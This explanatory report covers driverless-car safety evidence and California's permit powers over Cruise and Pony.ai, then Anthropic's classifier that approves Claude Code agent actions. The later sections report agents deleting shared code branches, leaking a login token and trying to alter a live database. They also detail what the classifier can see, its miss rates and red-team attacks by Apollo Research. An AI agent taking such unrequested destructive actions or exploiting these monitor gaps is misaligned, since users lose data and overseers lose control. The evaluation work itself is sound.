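The requirement can reveal more frequent problems, since a car that strands itself every 5,000 miles would do so about ten times in 50,000. The mileage is therefore a useful entry test, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven far enough to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in this table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

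| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The expected numbers come from police crash records and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They also raise the number of injury crashes for human drivers, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows are not adjusted for underreporting.

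The researchers count every vehicle involved in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, although the police record it as one crash. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

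The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because it depends on about three crashes. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if the report doesn't arrive in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, which would still be very large.

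Waymo is being compared with the average of all human driving, including drunk and distracted driving and old cars. That is a reasonable way to judge whether Waymo makes the roads safer than they are now, but it doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver, and no public data are good enough to show that. Newer cars, at least, don't seem to explain Waymo's better record. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, cited by Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

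The analysis also combines data from every software release since the service began, so a good average over 271 million miles is weak evidence about a release deployed last week.

### What independent researchers found

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 IIHS study led by Eric Teoh, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were involved in 64 crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the rate of injury crashes 81% below the human rate, very close to Waymo's own figure.

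Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little because it is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the four-city rate. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, a much larger reduction than 35%. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo may have had many minor collisions, but the gap is wide enough to deserve an explanation.

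The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes were police-reportable. Federal rules require companies to report even light contact that two human drivers might settle between themselves, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions and left out the minor cases. They thought this method would be unsustainable as the number of crashes grew.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found another problem with those descriptions: the companies write them. Jang had an LLM decide from the descriptions which crashes were police-reportable. It wrongly excluded 17.9% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag, although the company had recorded it elsewhere on the form. Anyone who relies on the descriptions alone will therefore miss some serious crashes.

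Using towing as a sign of severity can bias the comparison in the other direction, making self-driving cars look worse than they are. Companies often tow a self-driving car because it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. The federal data include 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Many self-driving cars also have nobody aboard to be injured when they crash. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

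Jang compared what happened after a crash, not how often cars crashed, so this does not mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears. In Jang's data, injuries are more common in crashes of occupied driverless cars than in driverless crashes overall. As a rough check, if Waymo's injury crashes rose by the same proportion, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 72%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain much of the difference.

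None of this evidence applies to other companies. Only Waymo has published enough mileage data for IIHS to calculate a crash rate. Jang could include the others only by comparing the types of crashes. That comparison shows that single-vehicle crashes make up a relatively small share of driverless cars' crashes, but not whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

### What the record shows about deaths

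Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same 271.3 million miles. The California State Assembly reported in June 2026 that self-driving car companies had told NHTSA of two deaths since 2021. Even if both involved Waymo, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over that distance about 43% of the time. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads.

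Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because 1.96/√96 is 0.2. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, more than 30 times Waymo's total, and a safer fleet would have to drive further. Showing only that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate would take fewer miles if the difference is large.

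Until then, the evidence is indirect. The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, since the two often come from the same kinds of crash. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

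### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

A company has to approve driving software before the software has a crash record. By September 2020, shortly before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. At today's benchmark for Phoenix, human drivers would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over 74,000 miles, so even a record of no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence of safety. Waymo had to rely on predictions from simulation and supervised driving. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that later crash data serve to check such predictions.

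Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the company now reviews a release:

1. Before the review, the specialists responsible for each of twelve criteria recommend targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews them, and an executive Safety Board approves them.
2. Engineers test the release in simulated conflicts that other road users start, and compare it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. They also predict its collision rate and compare that with a human benchmark.
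3. Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, improper stops, cybersecurity, and known hazards that the company has not yet resolved.
4. The specialists report their results, the committee makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides.
5. If the board approves the release, it also sets the conditions in which the cars may drive, the maximum mileage, how to divide that mileage among cities, and the stages of the rollout.
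6. Staff monitor the release on the road and can suspend all or part of the service.

Setting targets in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. But Waymo does not publish the targets, and its own employees set them, measure the results and make the decision. The board also weighs the twelve criteria together instead of requiring a pass on each. Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator is seldom enough to block a release, although single events have done so in the past. That flexibility is sensible when the criteria are so different, but an outsider can't tell whether the board has used it to approve a release it should have delayed.

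The mileage limit is a good safeguard because it bounds the harm if the prediction is wrong, but it also limits what Waymo can learn from crashes. Suppose a new release causes injury crashes at twice the current rate of 0.67 per million miles, and the first stage of its rollout is a million miles. Waymo would expect only one or two injury crashes, too few to distinguish the release from its predecessor. It would have to look at more frequent events, such as near misses and hard braking, to catch the problem at that stage.

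## How permission to drive without a human is restricted or withdrawn

Waymo's staff can take its cars off the road, but the state also needs a way to stop a company that won't act. Until April 2026, the California DMV could formally respond to a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit. It used this power against two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, according to the California State Assembly.

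### Cruise's expansion and the August fleet cut

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. City officials had complained since at least January 2023 that driverless cars were stopping in traffic for minutes to hours. California's DMV issued driving permits, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulated passenger service. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before expanding the service in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

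On August 10, 2023, the commission instead voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo operate throughout the city at all hours, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). Over the following days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. On the night of August 17, a Cruise car entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The passenger went to hospital with non-severe injuries.

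KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports Cruise's account of a collision between one of its cars and a fire engine. Cruise said that buildings hid the fire engine until it was close, that it was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light, and that the car braked but could not avoid the collision. Cruise also said its cars had interacted with emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times that year. If that total included driving past parked ambulances, it is weak evidence of how the cars handled a fire engine coming through a red light on the wrong side of the road.

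The DMV announced on August 18 that Cruise had agreed to halve its driverless fleet, according to Tech Brew (2023). Cruise would run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night until the DMV had finished its investigation and Cruise had improved safety. The cut was voluntary, although the DMV had warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits.

### The crash on October 2

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour. Its detection system had not registered her there, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

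Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. Both orders were suspensions, which Cruise could end by correcting the problems, although Newsday describes them as a revocation. Neither order covered testing with a safety driver.

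### The car's behaviour and the company's account

The DMV said it suspended the commercial permit because the car's behaviour showed that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The rules list these as separate grounds, so the DMV could have suspended the permit for the dragging even if Cruise had shown the whole video.

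One crash is very weak evidence about a crash rate, but this one exposed a fault in the software, which pulled over without checking for a person underneath. Any car running that software may do the same in a similar crash. California DMV (2023) used this reasoning in its order on driverless testing. The car had been operating under the commercial permit, but the DMV was concerned that Cruise's driverless test cars had the same weakness.

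The misrepresentation mattered because the DMV depends on companies for much of its evidence, and a company that leaves out the worst part of one crash may have left things out of other reports. Cruise later reviewed its past federal crash reports and added details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. That is somewhat reassuring, although Cruise did the review itself.

Federal authorities also pursued Cruise over its reporting. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on October 3, but its written reports of October 3 and 11 left out the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted filing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition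 that Cruise meet its obligations.

The utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told or failed to tell the authorities, not for how its car drove.

To get its permits back, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The suspension had no set length, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Engineers can test whether an update corrects a driving fault, but they have no comparable test of whether a company has become more honest. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors eventually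 stopped funding the robotaxi service.

### Pony.ai's false alarm

Pony.ai had lost its driverless testing permit two years earlier, after a much less serious crash. On October 28, 2021, one of its driverless cars turned right in Fremont and hit a road divider and a traffic sign, according to Claims Journal (2021). Nobody was hurt, and the crash involved no other vehicle.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) traces the crash to a safety check on the car's location. Tiny rounding errors triggered a false location mismatch, and the check shut down the driving system while the car was moving. The car hit the sign less than two and a half seconds later. A safety driver might have taken over in time, but this car had no one at the wheel.

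Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day. The DMV still suspended the driverless permit on November 19, the first time it had suspended one. It was unclear at the time which aspect of the crash had prompted the decision. As with Cruise, there were also questions about reporting, and NHTSA (2022) opened an audit of whether Pony.ai's reports on the crash were timely and accurate.

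The suspension still allowed Pony.ai to test with safety drivers, but the DMV revoked that permit in May 2022 because it had found numerous violations on the drivers' records, according to UPI (2022). A safety driver is a useful fallback only if that person drives well. By March 2025, California DMV (2025) again listed Pony.ai among the companies allowed to test with a safety driver.

### Why an all-or-nothing power is hard to use

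A suspension cancels safe trips along with dangerous ones. Suppose that 10% of a company's trips are downtown late at night, and that these trips cause 80% of its blocked streets. A ban on late-night downtown trips would prevent most of the blockages while cancelling only a tenth of the trips. A regulator that can only suspend the whole service will often decide that blocked streets don't justify it and wait for something worse. California DMV likewise explained, when it proposed new powers, that some incidents call for action short of a full suspension.

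Notice requirements could add further delay. *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the California Code of Regulations, normally required the DMV to give 30 days' written notice before suspending a commercial permit and 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit. The DMV could skip the notice if there was an immediate danger, but a car stuck at an intersection seldom appears to pose one.

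The August fleet cut was quick because Cruise agreed to it. A company that doubted the DMV would suspend its permit could have refused, leaving the DMV to choose between a suspension and doing nothing. But the DMV's lack of intermediate powers does not explain every delay. In October, the DMV waited 11 days after receiving the full video before suspending Cruise's permits.

### The restrictions added in April 2026

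Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, the California DMV can restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit. The table lists the main options and the problems each seems best suited to.

| Restriction | Useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars in an area | Blocked streets, and many cars failing together | Each remaining car is as likely to make a mistake as before |
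| A smaller area, lower speeds, or no driving on certain roads or in certain weather | Faults that occur mainly in known conditions | Does nothing about faults that can occur anywhere |
| Fewer hours | Problems at particular times, such as late at night | The same problem may occur in the permitted hours |
| A test driver or support worker in the car | Faults that a person can notice and correct | The person may react too late or trust the software too much |

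Cutting Cruise's fleet in August 2023 reduced the number of its cars that could block a street, but it did not correct the software that led one of them to drag a pedestrian that October. A human driver in that car would probably have prevented the dragging, since someone who had just felt the car run over a person would be unlikely to pull away.

Under the new rules, the DMV can act if a company fails to answer its request for information about an incident, or if federal authorities order the vehicle out of service. It can also act for any other reason that gives it good cause to find an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" fits the Cruise crash, in which a human driver hit the pedestrian first and the driverless car then worsened the injuries.

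The power to request information is a response to the incomplete video, but it won't help much if a company sends an incomplete reply. Police reports could provide a check on what companies send. Officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. It would be safer for the police to send the DMV a copy directly, so the evidence wouldn't depend on the company.

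A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The California State Assembly's account gives no figure that the data must reach. The rules for expansion are more exact. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company with a commercial permit for ordinary cars must drive at least 25,000 test miles when it applies to change its approved operating conditions. A similar requirement for lifting a restriction would make the decision easier to check, although 25,000 miles would be too few to show that a rare fault was gone.

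The rules also let local emergency officials temporarily ban driverless cars from a small area. Within two minutes of being notified, companies must direct any cars already inside to leave. This should keep cars away from a fire or a crash scene, but it would not have prevented the collision with the fire engine, which was still on its way to a call.

### Recalls that leave the cars on the road

A safety recall requires a company to correct a defect, but it does not normally take away permission to drive. If the defect is in the driving software, the company can correct it by installing a new version across the fleet, sometimes within a day.

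Pony.ai filed its recall report on March 3, 2022, more than four months after it had corrected the fault. NHTSA had told the company in February that it believed the software had a safety defect. The recall changed nothing in the cars, but it created a public record of the fault, the affected versions and the repair. Other companies could use that record to look for the same mistake in their own checks.

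Another recall dealt with sudden braking. NHTSA opened an investigation after several rear-end collisions in which Cruise cars braked inappropriately. It closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise issued a software recall meant to correct the calculations that led the cars to brake.

A recall is a good remedy when engineers know the cause of a fault and can test the repair. If they don't know the cause, the fault may recur if the cars keep driving while they look for it. The DMV could reduce that risk with a temporary restriction, such as keeping the cars out of the conditions in which the fault appeared or putting drivers back in them until the update was ready. A recall also can't correct false reporting, so Cruise's update dealt with only one of the DMV's two grounds.

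### When a whole fleet has the same weakness

The Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, and an update has since improved how they interpret signals during a blackout. In a power cut, cars across a city face the same problem at once, whereas one dead traffic signal might delay a few cars.

An average failure rate can hide this danger. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck each day. If the failures are independent, about one car gets stuck each day, and ten or more get stuck on the same day only about once in 9 million days. If instead all 1,000 get stuck together once every 1,000 days, and never separately, the average is still one car a day. A city can easily remove one car a day, but it would struggle to clear 1,000 at once, particularly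 if ambulances needed the same streets.

Human drivers also cause jams when traffic signals fail, but they don't all react the same way. Some hesitate at a dark junction while others work out whose turn it is. The cars in a driverless fleet share software, so people can also exploit a shared weakness to disable the fleet deliberately. In 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, which a human driver could have removed.

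One update can correct every car that shares the software, but only after the company has recognised the problem, and a city may have to deal with the stopped cars before then. Limiting the number of cars in each area is the most direct protection, because it caps how many can fail together even if nobody can predict the cause. Companies must now also report whether several of their cars became stuck at the same time, which should help the DMV tell a series of separate faults from one that affects the whole fleet.

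### Numerical limits and judgment

California uses numbers to decide when a company may apply to expand, but mostly judgment to decide when to restrict that company. The advantage of a numerical limit is that everyone knows it before anything goes wrong, and outsiders can check whether the regulator followed it.

Numerical limits work best for frequent events. Take a fleet of 200 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, for a total of 900,000 miles in 30 days. If cars normally get stuck once every 10,000 miles, the company should expect 90 cases a month. A limit of 110 would be exceeded by chance in only about 2% of months. If the true rate doubled, the fleet would almost certainly exceed the limit in the first month. (This calculation assumes independent failures, so the DMV would need a separate limit for cars that fail together.)

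Serious injuries are too rare for this approach. At Waymo's rate, the same fleet would have a crash with a serious injury or death roughly every eight years. Even a fleet ten times as dangerous would have one only about every ten months, so a regulator that waited for a reliable rate could leave a dangerous fault uncorrected for years.

A regulator using judgment can act after one revealing event. No sensible limit on the crash rate would have stopped Cruise because of October 2, since the dragging was part of a single crash that a human driver had started. A crash rate also can't measure whether a company's account is honest. But the "unreasonable risk" standard gives officials a lot of room to delay. It also leaves companies unsure what would make them lose their permission, which may make them less willing to volunteer bad news.

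A regulator could also respond automatically to events it has named in advance. Utah's newer medical pilots, for example, return every case to physicians after a severe adverse event. California could require a human in the car after any crash with a serious injury, until the DMV had examined the complete recording. This would give the company a strong reason to hand over the recording quickly. But it would also take driverless cars out of service after crashes they did nothing to cause, so a short restriction would be easier to justify than an indefinite one.

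NHTSA tried to get Cruise to specify numerical conditions for cutting back its operations. Under the consent order, the company had to report every 90 days on the benchmarks it used to maintain or expand its operations, and on any that would require it to cut them back. The reports had to include the thresholds, and Cruise had to agree with NHTSA on which safety measures to report. Numerical thresholds are more precise than a general test of unreasonable risk, although Cruise would still have chosen its own. General Motors gave up the robotaxi service before the order's two-year term ended, so the thresholds never had to limit a growing driverless fleet.

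## How a classifier replaced permission prompts in a coding agent

The maker of a coding agent decides how much the agent may do without asking, and users can change the setting. The agent doesn't need a permit like the ones California issues for driverless cars. It is an LLM connected to tools that read and edit files, run commands and use the internet. Given a task such as fixing a bug, it chooses an action, the tools carry it out, and it uses the result to choose the next one. A long task can take hundreds of actions. Nearly all are harmless, but one wrong command can delete a database or publish a password.

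Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the main means of approving or blocking these actions on several of its plans.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

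A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users review requests carelessly. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This is also weak evidence, since users may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

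By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered every command that runs code in a language such as Python, and such code can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

Switching off permission prompts had known dangers. In incidents that Anthropic logged internally, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Users could instead run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what its commands can reach, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

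### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched the classifier on March 24, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It was part of an optional setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the launch as a research preview for customers on the Team plan and recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. People who had already chosen another default kept it, although Anthropic would ask some of them once whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore mainly affected people who were still answering prompts. Auto mode should be compared with that, not with having every prompt switched off, because almost any check would be an improvement on none.

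Anthropic soon expanded the use of auto mode. According to its *permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval. On October 22, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company's published data cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for apps where people do other kinds of work.

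### The order of judgment

In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules settle the routine cases. Claude Code can read a project file without asking, for example, and it can't run a command that the user has put on a deny list. A user can also write a rule that always requires a human answer.
2. The classifier judges most of what remains, starting with a fast filter. The filter gives a yes or no without any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
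3. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons step by step. This second verdict decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files it has opened. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. But if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. When Anthropic included the omitted text, the classifier did worse on its test of dangerous actions. Showing it only the commands made it miss even fewer dangerous actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly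 asked for.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change these limits.

The fallback mostly handles false alarms and agents that keep trying something forbidden. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 false alarms after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. Three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so they usually have a common cause. Anthropic says the cause is usually that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Dangerous commands that the classifier wrongly approves don't add to the count, so they never trigger the fallback.

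If the classifier doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. When Gmail's spam checks failed in January 2026, it instead delivered the mail with a warning. Both choices make sense. An agent whose command is blocked usually just has to try again, while a deletion may be permanent.

### What the March tests measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before launch. The fast filter had fewer misses than the full procedure but many more false alarms.

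| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoned check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode needed the second stage to save anyone work. With the filter alone, a session would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 harmless actions and return to manual prompts. Whether the extra misses were worth it depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and adds about one miss per 10,000 actions. It is then worthwhile unless a miss is more than roughly 780 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be the case if the miss deletes a production database.

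The 17% figure is also very uncertain. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

The 52 cases may also have been easier to catch than most. Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

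In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate, 81%, for auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and attributes the gap to the different workload.

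In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skipped all prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who checked every action carefully. It also said auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Making auto mode the default for people who answered prompts therefore required new evidence about how carefully they reviewed them.

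### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as usual. Once in each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of the real prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

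The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers stopped and how many only the classifier stopped, and the rest of the table follows from those figures.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
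| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Each command went to both a person and the classifier, so the comparison is paired. Both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110, so only the 806 on which they disagreed can show which is better. If people and the classifier were equally good, about 403 of those disagreements would favor each. The actual split was 800 to 6 in the classifier's favor, which chance would almost never produce. The classifier's advantage is 75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 78.

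Pairing also shows that a typical person would add little as a second check. If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the person, 110 would have got through instead of 116. People stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the classifier's misses were also harder for people to spot. If the two sets of mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6.

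People also did worse later in a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have made manual approval reliable.

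### Would a careful reviewer do better?

The study compares the classifier with a typical user in an artificial setting. The testers had no work of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than people working on their own projects. They were also unfamiliar with the projects, whereas a developer may recognise the name of a live database that a stranger wouldn't. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

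These differences would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would stop about 54%, far below the classifier's 89%. The study strongly supports the classifier for the average user answering a stream of prompts. It doesn't show whether the classifier would outperform an engineer who makes ten changes a week to a payment system and reads every one. Anthropic could have tested that by including experienced reviewers who knew the project and had only a few commands to check.

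The 89% figure may also be too high for real use. The planted commands were chosen because they were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager agent's actions often look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. The 52 real cases from March are closer to that problem, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the August study used. If the testers saw variations on a few dozen, the narrow confidence intervals apply more to those commands than to dangerous commands in general.

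The study also did not test for false alarms, so refusing harmless requests did not count against people. People who reject 3% of requests may be refusing many harmless ones. The omission probably understated the classifier's advantage, since its measured false-alarm rate in March was only 0.4%.

Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that some customers do this. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

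The advice is sound, but it works only if the user recognises a high-stakes task and then reviews it much better than the testers did. Leaving auto mode also removes the classifier's check. For the most dangerous commands, a rule that always requires a human answer is a better option, because the user can stay in auto mode for everything else. A user can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, and the classifier will treat that instruction as a reason to block the action. But shortening a long conversation can remove the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

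### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

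This comparison is much weaker evidence than the study with testers. Its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes may have had sessions flagged at different rates. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can check whether the rates differed.

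Users also chose their own mode at the time. Those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better backups, or they may have run longer sessions with more chances for something to go wrong. A model grader may also miss the same dangers as the classifier. If both classify a harmful deletion as harmless, the harm won't appear in the results. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used could have checked a sample.

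Anthropic could have gotten better evidence from the August rollout by changing the default for a random half of accounts first, waiting a month, and comparing how often each half restored deleted files or reported damage. That comparison would have included every session and not depended on users' choices.

Among business customers, people who used auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes, but they may have been enthusiastic users who were more productive anyway. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. This benefit is better supported, since auto mode removes prompts.

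### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic paid for two outside tests of how the classifier handles attacks. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also introduced new misses, about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

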